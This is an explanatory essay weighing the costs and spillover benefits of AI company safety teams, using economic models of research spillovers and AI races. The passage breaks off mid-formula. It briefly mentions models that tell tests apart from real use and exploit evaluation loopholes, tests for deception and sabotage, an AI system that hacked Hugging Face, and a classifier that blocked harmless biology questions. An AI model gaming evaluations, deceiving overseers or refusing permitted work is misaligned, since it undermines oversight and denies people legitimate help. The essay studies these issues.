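# Whether AI companies lose by employing safety teams, even when the wider field gains

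## What safety teams do, and the argument that they are a mistake for the company

Companies that build large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams, whose main job is to find, study or reduce harms from the company's own models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe theirs as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. Anthropic has several groups, including an Alignment team, which looks for ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless, and a Frontier Red Team, which studies what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Most large developers also have written plans for managing risks as their models improve. The second *International AI Safety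 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025.

A safety team costs its company money, and much of what it learns helps people elsewhere. So a team could do a lot of good for the field, meaning everyone outside the company who works on or depends on AI safety, and still be a bad decision for the company. Whether it is a bad decision depends partly on the work the team does.

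### Four kinds of safety work

Some safety work goes into the product itself. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in 2026, indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company therefore added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. When the classifier flags something, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the first version blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments and retrained it. In testing, these changes cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The new version still blocked requests involving professional drug development and virology.

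Safety teams also test models for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing the company's model Astra against this level with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. When tested on an in-house set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. In the expert assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and delayed parts of its development and release for several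 weeks while strengthening protections. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, often concerns models that do not exist yet. One open problem is how people could supervise a model more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on a small stand-in for this problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is the fraction of the largest possible gain over the teacher that the student achieves, so 0 means the student did no better than its teacher and 1 means it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, given tools and a shared forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, for about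 $18,000 in computing. Anthropic then tried the best method on one of its commercial models, using its regular training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

Finally, teams publish research and give away tools. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free set of alignment tests that works on any company's language model. One AI model simulates situations in which the tested model might deceive or flatter a user, or help with a harmful request, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Shah and Farquhar report that the safety team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, has built an auditing tool called Gram on top of Petri. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development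 to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry will see its results as neutral.

These kinds of work overlap. Google DeepMind's team used to avoid the day-to-day problems of Gemini, the company's current model family, because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed to teach little about future risks. Shah and Farquhar write that part of the team now picks projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with Gemini staff to get them into production. The same work can then improve a current product, prepare for a later model and end up in a public paper, which makes it hard to say how much of a team's budget goes to the company's own needs and how much to everyone else's.

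### Externalities, public goods and spillovers

The argument rests on an economic idea that is older than AI and can be explained with car brakes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early application of this idea to AI, uses the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Weak brakes endanger the driver, who chose the car, and also the cyclist in front, who had no say. The cyclist's injury is a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the sale. Better brakes produce a positive externality, because the cyclist is safer without paying for it. The driver may pay extra for his own safety but probably not for the cyclist's, so the carmaker earns little from protecting the cyclist.

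Now suppose the carmaker's engineers work out why the brakes fail and publish the answer. One firm's use of the answer doesn't leave less for other firms, and once it is published, nobody can stop a firm from using it. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. The cyclist's gain and the rival carmakers' gain are both spillovers, which are benefits of one company's work that reach others who did not pay for it.

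Safety research on AI is much like the published brake study. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as essentially a public good and gives two reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory research. The first is that the benefits spill over to other companies. The second is that the cost is fixed and upfront. A study costs the same whether one company or ten use it, and the company that runs it pays before anyone knows whether it will work. Product safeguards differ because they don't make a rival's model safer, though they can still create an externality. If Anthropic's biology classifier stops an attack, for example, the public benefits without paying.

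### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. The safety team's work helps the field.
2. Most of the benefit of that work goes to others, not to the company.
3. The company bears the cost of the team.
4. What returns to the company, through better products, a better reputation and fewer legal and regulatory troubles, is less than that cost.
5. A choice that lowers the company's value is a mistake for the company.

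Therefore, employing the team is a mistake for the company.

The conclusion depends on all three premises about the company, which are 3, 4 and 5. If a foundation pays for the team's salaries and computing power, premise 3 fails, and even a small return may leave the company better off. Premise 4 fails if, for example, the team costs $50 million a year but brings in $60 million of profit from hospitals and banks that would otherwise buy from someone else. The company is then $10 million ahead, however much its rivals learned for free. Premise 5 fails if the company exists partly for a public purpose, since it may then have chosen to give up some profit for that purpose.

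Premises 1 and 2, by contrast, give a reason to suspect that premise 4 is true, and they explain why people outside the company might want the team to continue even if its owners do not. But both can be true of a team that makes its company money, and both can be false of one that loses money, such as a team whose work helps nobody.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 2 alone. Premise 2 compares the company's share of the benefit with everyone else's, while premise 4 compares it with the cost of the team. A company that keeps only a tenth of a benefit worth $1 billion still gets $100 million, which is more than enough to cover a team that cost $50 million.

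*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows the same gap between the two premises in a formal model. One provider sells access to its AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes errors, like giving customers unqualified legal advice, and the agencies bear the costs. If the provider pays for safety training, errors fall at all the agencies. The provider can then bargain for higher access fees, but the agencies keep part of the gain, so the provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the whole industry's profits.

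The provider in Tsoy's model cares only about its own profit, yet it still pays for some extra safety training, though less than would be best for the industry, if it has enough clients or bargains well enough. Spillovers reduce the amount worth spending, but they do not by themselves turn the spending into a loss. It is less clear how far this applies to real safety teams, because the model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of a team like Google DeepMind's. Its basic version also assumes that accidents do not hurt the provider's reputation or expose it to liability, so two of the three returns named in premise 4 are largely missing. The model is good evidence against inferring premise 4 directly from premise 2, but it provides little evidence about whether premise 4 is true of OpenAI or Anthropic.

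### Three distinctions

A team can be too large without losing money overall, and the two problems have different remedies. Imagine a team of 100 people that costs $100 million a year and brings the company $130 million. The 20 least useful positions cost $20 million and bring in $5 million, so the company should cut them and would be $15 million better off. Closing the whole team because some of the spending was wasteful would leave the company $30 million worse off. In economists' terms, the marginal benefit of the last positions is below their marginal cost, but the team's total benefit is above its total cost.

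Individual safeguards can be too broad in the same way. Anthropic's first biology classifier blocked many harmless questions, and the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. But Anthropic writes that the alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards were much better, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. If that is right, an overly broad classifier was worth more to the company than no classifier, because it let Anthropic start selling the model for everything other than biology.

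It also matters whether a decision was bad when the company made it or only turned out badly. Someone who reviewed Anthropic's teacher-and-student experiment in April 2026 would have found an impressive score on small models and no clear gain on a commercial one. Judged by its effect on the product, the experiment failed. But a cheap experiment with a modest chance of a large benefit can be worth running even if it fails. This one cost $18,000, excluding salaries, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

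In August Anthropic reported a follow-up in which one Claude model looked for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it found a training method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic had released. The company did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Even if they would, the decision to run the first experiment should be judged by what Anthropic could reasonably have expected before it spent the money, not by the discouraging result in April or the encouraging one in August.

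Finally, a safety team could be a mistake even if safety work is not, because a company can do the work without a separate team. Companies have reorganized this work more than once. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team meant to prevent AI from disempowering or wiping out humanity. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into wider research efforts, Morris (2024) reported in *Fortune*. In July 2026 the company put its safety teams under a new vice president responsible for both research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the reason was that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving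 as part of company reorganization*. Google DeepMind has kept its safety team but given other teams more of the work. Much of the work under its safety framework used to happen inside the safety team, and Shah and Farquhar write that it is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google.

A safety team should often be compared with other staff doing the same work, rather than with no safety work at all. If the engineers who build the product would run the same tests just as well for less money, the tests are still worth running, but employing a separate team is a mistake. However, the work may shrink once it is nobody's main job. According to Tech Brew, when the *New Yorker* asked OpenAI for interviews with researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's remark is weak evidence of what a large research staff does. Better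 evidence would be how many safety tests OpenAI ran before and after each reorganization, and how often the results changed a launch.

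## What the field gains, and why the company captures only part of it

Some of a safety team's work becomes available to everyone as soon as the company publishes it. Once a company has described a training method that makes models more honest, a rival can copy the method without repeating the experiments that led to it. A free test such as Petri is even easier to adopt, because a rival only has to run it.

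Findings that depend on the company's own access are harder for outsiders to replace. An academic can study a released model through the same interface as any customer, but usually cannot see how the model behaved before safety training, what it did when the company used it internally, or what millions of users asked it to do. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' own security analyses when they report that state-associated groups and other malicious actors use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

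Governments need this information early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A company's test results are among the few kinds of evidence that can be available before the harm occurs, but they can mislead. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. An outsider who reads a reassuring result often has no way to check it.

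### Whether the field gains at all

Some critics think these teams mostly produce reassurance. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model reliably safe while companies keep enlarging it and connecting it to more of the world. Makers of cars, medical devices and kitchen appliances first narrow down what a machine is for and who will use it, but a general-purpose model is meant for everyone and for almost any task. If Remmelt is right about this, a safety team can add little actual safety.

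A safety team can still make a company seem much safer. An AI company needs investors, customers, staff and regulators to tolerate what it is doing, and they are more likely to do so if it employs serious people who publish alignment research. Some of those who would otherwise have pushed for limits on larger models then don't. Remmelt thinks such limits would do far more good than the research, and that the team is therefore harmful overall.

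One reader replied that this would mean the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety, and wanted a much more robust argument before believing that. The reader was also more hopeful about the research, because methods for controlling AI systems don't have to work on arbitrarily powerful ones. They may only have to work long enough for people to get important safety research out of the systems they control. Remmelt answered that people who say this have not investigated whether there are fundamental limits to controlling such systems.

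They also disagreed about how safety teams affect a company's image. The reader doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, better research hardly changes how safe the company looks. Remmelt called this a fair argument. The reader added that a team that monitors dangerous capabilities well could make its company look less safe, early enough for outsiders to act. Remmelt replied that monitoring is great marketing, because needing a whole team to watch for dangerous capabilities implies that the company's products are very powerful.

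OpenAI's tests of Astra fit both views. Announcing that a model can break into well-protected software is alarming, and it also advertises the model's abilities. But the results led OpenAI to delay parts of the release, so the tests did more than improve its image.

If Remmelt is right, the first premise of the argument against safety teams is false, and the fourth is also doubtful. By making its company look safer than it is, a safety team wins the company customers and political goodwill. The team would then be a good investment for the company but bad for everyone else.

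The team's work might also have happened anyway, because companies spend more on safety after visible failures and governments become more willing to regulate. After an AI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, other AI companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. If a safety team prevents the next incident of this kind, the public sees fewer problems, the pressure eases, and companies and governments do less than they otherwise would. Safety may end up roughly where it would have been without the team.

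In the most pessimistic version, the safety team does some harm by removing early warnings without solving the underlying problem. While AI systems are too weak to take over the world, people can survive a serious failure and learn from it. Without that warning, they are less prepared for the same kind of failure later, when it might be irreversible.

People who make this argument accept that it does not cover research with little effect on visible incidents, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment in general or methods for verifying an international treaty. They still want people who care about the worst risks to do the ordinary work, because staff who aim only for good scores may hide a model's faults and end up with a deceptive model. The pessimistic version is also less certain than it looks, because a small incident that nobody prevents may prompt work that prevents a larger one,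 so the number of large warnings may not change much.

I think the argument is strongest for quiet repairs.

If a safety team fixes a fault and tells nobody, outsiders lose the warning an incident would have given them and learn nothing from the fix. A published test of dangerous capabilities gives them a warning without the damage. People learned from OpenAI's assessment, not from an attack on the browser's users, that Astra could break out of a browser's sandbox. Publishing a fix helps even if rivals would have found it later. If a company publishes a fix in March that an incident would have forced its rivals to invent in September, the field avoids the incident and gains six months of protection.

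Safety research could also help reckless companies overtake cautious ones. When researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, a cautious company will adopt it even without regulation, and the extra computing costs and delays will slow it relative to competitors that ignore the safeguard. Better models attract more investment and help to build their successors, so a small lead can grow, and the company that tests least may end up in front. Researchers have studied the same trade-off between speed and safety in formal models of AI races.

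This worry depends on safeguards being slow and expensive enough to change who leads, which even a defender of the argument considers perhaps its weakest premise. The leading companies have had similar capabilities despite differences in how carefully they test. Some safety research also reduces the drawbacks of caution, as when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. The usual proposed remedy is regulation that holds every company to the same standard, and regulators need researchers to develop the tests they would require. The worry is therefore a better reason to fund policy work alongside research than to stop the research.

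The field probably gains most from work that outsiders can use or check, which is also the hardest work for the company to charge for.

### Why research is hard to sell

Richard Nelson explained the general problem in a 1959 paper on the economics of basic research. A company stops funding research when the revenue it expects no longer covers the cost, even if the benefit to society would. The gap between what the company earns and what society gains is wider for basic research, because the results are often useful in businesses the company isn't in. A company with many kinds of products is more likely to have a use for an unexpected result. By this reasoning, Google should capture more of the value of an unexpected safety finding than a company that sells only a chatbot.

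Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons to expect private companies to invest too little in research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken a company's incentive to succeed. A company can charge for only part of what it discovers. And information costs little or nothing to pass on, so any substantial price keeps out people who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest for basic research, whose results are used only in other research.

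Safety findings are hard to sell, even to a willing buyer. As Arrow pointed out, a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. Suppose a safety team discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. To convince a rival that the discovery is worth paying for, the team has to name the method, and the rival can then drop it without paying. Patents solve only part of the problem, because using information tends to reveal it, and employees who change jobs take it with them.

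A company that can make others pay for using its work may keep much more of the benefit. Arrow considered an inventor who lowers production costs in a competitive industry and collects a royalty. If the cost per unit falls from $10 to $9, the inventor charges $1 per unit, the price stays at $10, and the inventor keeps the whole gain. Customers get a share only if the invention cuts costs so far that the inventor earns more from a lower price and higher sales. How much others gain therefore depends on what the company can charge for, as well as on how useful the work is to them.

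In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) later revised part of his account. He writes that he had been partly captive to the idea that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, but studying the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not as they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theoretical work and a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to think that much basic research starts from practical problems like this one.

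A lot of safety research is mixed in the same way. Someone who investigates why a model deceived a user may find both a general fact about training and a way to fix the model the company sells, so research that looks basic can still make money. Nelson still thinks patents on scientific findings slow progress by limiting who can work with them. A company that publishes a safety finding lets more people build on it, but gives up the chance to be the only one using it.

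### The captured share

The company's return on a piece of safety work can be written as

return = s × B − C,

where B is the total benefit to everyone, s is the captured share, meaning the fraction of B that comes back to the company, and C is the cost. Society's return is B − C. Society gains whenever B is greater than C, but the company gains only if s is greater than C/B.

Suppose a company spends $10 million on a test that detects deception in language models, and gives the test away. The test saves the company $3 million in later repairs. It also saves four rivals $3 million each and is worth $15 million to users whom the models would otherwise have misled. The total benefit is $30 million, of which the company captures 10%. After subtracting the cost of the test, society gains $20 million, but the company loses $7 million. If the company could charge each rival $2 million, it would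 make a $1 million profit, and each rival would still save $1 million.

For innovations in general, the share seems to be well above 10%. The textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation* reports that, across a range of economic studies, inventors kept between a third and a half of the total value of their innovations. The company would break even on the deception test with a one-third share and make $5 million with a one-half share. But it gives this test away, and companies usually gain more from products they sell than from products they give away.

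The total benefit is also hard to estimate in advance. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes invention as combining ideas, with each new idea greatly increasing the number of possible combinations. A safety finding could therefore be worth far more than anyone expected when the company paid for it. Most of that extra value would probably go to whoever made the later combinations, so it would raise B and lower s.

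Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the modern three-point seat belt, which crosses both the chest and the lap. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free, though it could have charged them. If they would have paid $1 per car on 10 million cars a year, for example, this decision cost Volvo $10 million a year.

In return, Volvo strengthened its reputation for safety. It is hard to say how much opening the patent helped, because Volvo also had the belt in its own cars early and could have advertised it while collecting royalties. The case shows that a company can give away a valuable safety invention and stay in business, but it is weak evidence that doing so was profitable.

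### When rivals use the research

Rivals may use the company's research to compete with it, so the company could lose more than the fees it might have charged them. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that companies produce more research when they use it themselves and less when their rivals use it.

The working version of the paper, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), covers 3,807 listed US manufacturers and their scientific publications between 1980 and 2015. The researchers counted a patent's citation of a company's publication as internal use if the patent belonged to the same company and as a spillover if it belonged to a rival, giving more weight to closer competitors.

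Arora and colleagues then compared these counts with each company's stock market value relative to its assets. Companies were worth more when their own patents cited their science and less when rivals' patents did. Good research both attracts citations and raises a company's value, which could hide some of the damage done when rivals use it. To address this, they used differences in research tax credits, which made it cheaper for some rivals than for others to develop and patent inventions. By these estimates, it takes about 0.63 citations from a company's own patents to make up for one from a rival's. The margins of error are wide, and they do not claim that the estimates show cause and effect.

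Rivals' use of a company's research has also grown faster than the company's own use of it. Internal and rival citations were equally common in 1990, but rival citations were twice as likely by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). It takes 0.63 internal citations to offset one rival citation, so the loss from two rival citations is slightly more than the gain from one internal citation.

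A company can still gain from its research when rivals capture much of the value. In the 1970s Xerox ran the Palo Alto Research Center, whose discoveries frequently reached Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox may have captured only a small share of their value, but Arora and colleagues note that inventions closer to its main business, such as the laser printer, let it recoup its investment, at least for a time.

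These results may overstate the damage that safety spillovers do. A company loses customers when a rival copies its better printer. It may also lose some customers who care about safety when a rival copies its test for deception, but that rival becomes less likely to cause an accident that damages trust in the whole industry. The damage probably depends on the type of safety work. Rivals get a better product from copying a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably, but they get little they can sell from copying an auditing tool.

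### Research as a way to use other people's research

Companies also have a reason to do research even if they cannot keep the results to themselves. In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies pay for scientific research. As Arora and colleagues summarize his answer, research often produces something of commercial value, and even when it doesn't, it enables a company to benefit from academic science. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had developed a similar idea in 1989, that a company that does its own research is better at recognizing and using what others discover. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

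Spillovers therefore give companies reasons both for and against employing researchers. Google DeepMind could build its auditing tool Gram on top of Petri because it already employed people who knew how to audit models. A company without such people could download Petri for free but still struggle to interpret the results or fix the problems it found. If B in the formula above covers only the team's own discoveries, the company should add the value of what the team lets it learn from others.

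The early history of corporate research gives this idea some support. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) studies US companies in the 1920s and 1930s. Inventions increasingly relied on science, and American universities could not meet the companies' needs, so some companies did their own research. These companies tended to be large, technologically advanced and in concentrated industries, and their research seems to have led to novel patents and high market values. Today's leading AI companies are in a similar position, because academics without access to unreleased models cannot do all the safety research the companies need.

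Newer evidence is less encouraging. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies responded little or not at all to abstract advances in public science. People trained at universities helped companies innovate, but inventions from universities and public institutes reduced companies' demand for their own research. If safety research works the same way, good free tools from outside could replace part of a company's safety team.

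Absorptive capacity also justifies a small team better than a large one. A company needs enough specialists to notice useful outside work and adapt it to its own models. Additional researchers may produce valuable findings for the field, but they add little to what the company can learn from others.

### When the beneficiaries are customers

A company has a better chance of being paid when its customers benefit, because it already charges them. Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its competing customers shows how much of the benefit the provider can recover. The model has four steps:

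1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. The provider bargains with each customer firm over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to do on its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for consumers.

Everyone in Tsoy's model looks ahead, so Tsoy works out the last step first. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors has lower costs and can take business from other agencies, so part of its gain is their loss. With eight agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cost reduction at all eight raises each agency's profit by only 30% as much as the same reduction would if one agency alone had it. Each agency decides as if it were the only one improving, so together they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. That does not mean they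 spend too much from the public's point of view, because industry profit leaves out the harm that errors do to consumers.

The provider's training suits each agency less well than the agency's own training would, but the provider pays once and all eight agencies benefit. Suppose that n units of provider training, counting what the model already has, do as much for each agency as √n units of the agency's own training, and that a unit costs $1 million for everyone. At n = 16, one more unit from the provider saves each agency about an eighth of a unit. Across eight agencies that adds up to one unit, so the extra training just pays for itself, and 16 units is the best level for the industry.

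The provider stops earlier because it recovers only part of these savings through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it recovers half and stops at n = 4. Tsoy's general formula for this case is

n = (φmρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, m is the number of customers, ρ measures how well the provider's training carries over to their tasks, and λ and λₚ are the costs of a unit of training for a customer and for the provider. The level that is best for the industry is the same expression without φ.

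In this example, the shortfall wastes money but does not make the chatbots less safe. Suppose each agency wants the equivalent of five units of its own training. If the provider stops at 4 units, each agency gets two units' worth from the provider and buys three more. If the provider goes up to 16, each agency gets four and buys one. The first arrangement costs the industry $4 million more. The agencies would pay the provider extra to avoid this, but each negotiates only its own fee, after the provider has chosen how much training to do. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the provider could help.

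If the provider does so much training that its customers do none, the provider alone determines how safe the chatbots are. It may then spend less than would be best for the industry, because it still recovers only part of the benefit, or more, because its fees now reflect how much each customer wants to outdo the others. More customers also give the provider a stronger reason to invest, which favors companies that sell to thousands of businesses. However, Tsoy's main model has only one provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, which probably weakens their bargaining power and lowers the share of the benefit they can recover.

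Companies will find it harder to charge for reducing catastrophic risks, which the model leaves out. An agency will pay for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice less often because the agency bears the cost of that advice. But most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be customers of the company whose AI was used, and no customer's access fee would cover what preventing the attack is worth to those victims.

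## What a safety team costs in pay, computing power and delay

A company with a safety team spends money on pay and computing power, releases products later, and loses sales because of the team's restrictions. Together these make up C in the formula for the company's return. AI companies do not publish their safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them. Anthropic disclosed much of its finances to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, but its draft prospectus left out how much it spends on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The company told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive," that the returns are unclear, and that it has to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety.

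### Pay, and the work researchers could do instead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion went to computing power for research and training, $2.7 billion to computing power for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch relies on press reports of the company's finances, calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative, and does not list safety spending separately. If the safety teams accounted for a tenth of the $2.9 billion, for example, they would have cost $290 million, or about 3% of all spending.

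Pay understates the cost of a researcher who is hard to replace. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and could bring in $3 million by making models cheaper to train. Putting her on safety costs the company $1 million if it can hire someone equally good for the training work, and $3 million if it can't. Few people know how to train the largest models, so the higher figure is probably closer for some members of a safety team, but not for most.

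Revenue per employee is a poor guide to this loss. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. One more engineer would add much less than that, because most of the revenue depends on models and chips the company already has.

### Safety's share of staff and publications

Estimates of headcount are rough. In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who work on safety at the big AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries perhaps 400 people. Even if all 400 worked at Anthropic, they would be about 8% of its staff in September. But any such count depends on who qualifies, and this one leaves out product engineers who run safety tests as part of another job. At Google, those engineers now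 do much of this testing.

Job postings are another possible measure. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Leading AI companies*. The share of those postings that are for safety jobs would reflect hiring plans rather than existing staff, so a company that had just finished building a large safety team would seem to care little about safety. The share could also misstate hiring plans because one posting can cover one job or ten.

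In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke instead collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share of the publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The three companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

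The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that Finke's program seemed to skip a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. A harder problem to fix is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't work out what share of all their research is about safety. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke's method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

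Safety papers have become more common across the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers at the research venues it covers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. These papers come from universities as well as companies, so we can't infer much about company budgets from the increase. But a company can now read far more outside safety research for free.

### Computing power

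The best direct measure so far comes from Anthropic, which published statistics about its own research in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is well below the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI once pledged to a single team.

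The 6% figure covers the week of July 13 to July 20 and includes alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). That week may not be typical. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the safety share. Some safety research also needs skilled people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so a company could have a large safety team that uses little computing power.

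Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 about 60% of its computing bill went to research and training. If that was still true, safety's 6% share came to about $360 million in the quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it suggests that Anthropic now spends more on computing power for safety than on pay for its safety staff.

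Closing the team would not save this money, at least not soon, because Anthropic has signed contracts to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power even if it goes unused. It would free the chips for other uses, such as serving more customers or running more training experiments. When Anthropic is short of computing power, those uses can be worth more than the rent on the chips.

### Why delay can cost more than pay

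Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and freely downloadable models were about four months behind. The price of a standard amount of AI text processing also fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A model released six weeks late therefore has less time before rivals match it, and it sells at a lower price.

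Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise sales by 20%, and safety tests delay it by six weeks. The company would miss about $1.6 billion in sales. If it keeps 40% of that after paying for the computing power that serves customers, as in 2025, it would lose about $630 million in profit. By comparison, paying 300 safety researchers $1 million each would cost $300 million a year. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the new model instead of buying from someone else.

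A safety team may cause only part of a delay. If the company would have waited anyway, because the model was unreliable or an outside tester had raised an alarm, the team added nothing to the delay. A safety team's work can also shorten a delay, as Anthropic's biology classifier did for Fable 5.

### Racing for a prize

Delay hurts a company even more if being first brings a large and lasting advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone.

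Suppose two teams each care only about winning safely, and the leader's skill is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it will, because a nearly 30% chance of a safe win is better than none. The leader has to go down to 0.2 before the rival has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety, and the probability of disaster is then 80%.

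Teams that mind losing less can afford more caution. If each team values the other's safe win half as much as its own, the leader can choose 0.4. The rival could still overtake by going below 0.2, but a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's. The general rule is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where s is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead in skill, and e is the fraction of the prize's value that a team loses if the other one wins safely. A company with a long lead can therefore afford a cautious safety team. A company that is level with its rivals can't, unless it also cares about what happens when they win.

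Some experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects how safely people act. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. But the races were short and simple, unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

Newer models include the possibility that a catastrophe would ruin every company, whoever caused it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer a month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. Danger here means the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. A racing lab accepts the month only if it reduces that danger by at least

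Nr + κ(N − 1)π,
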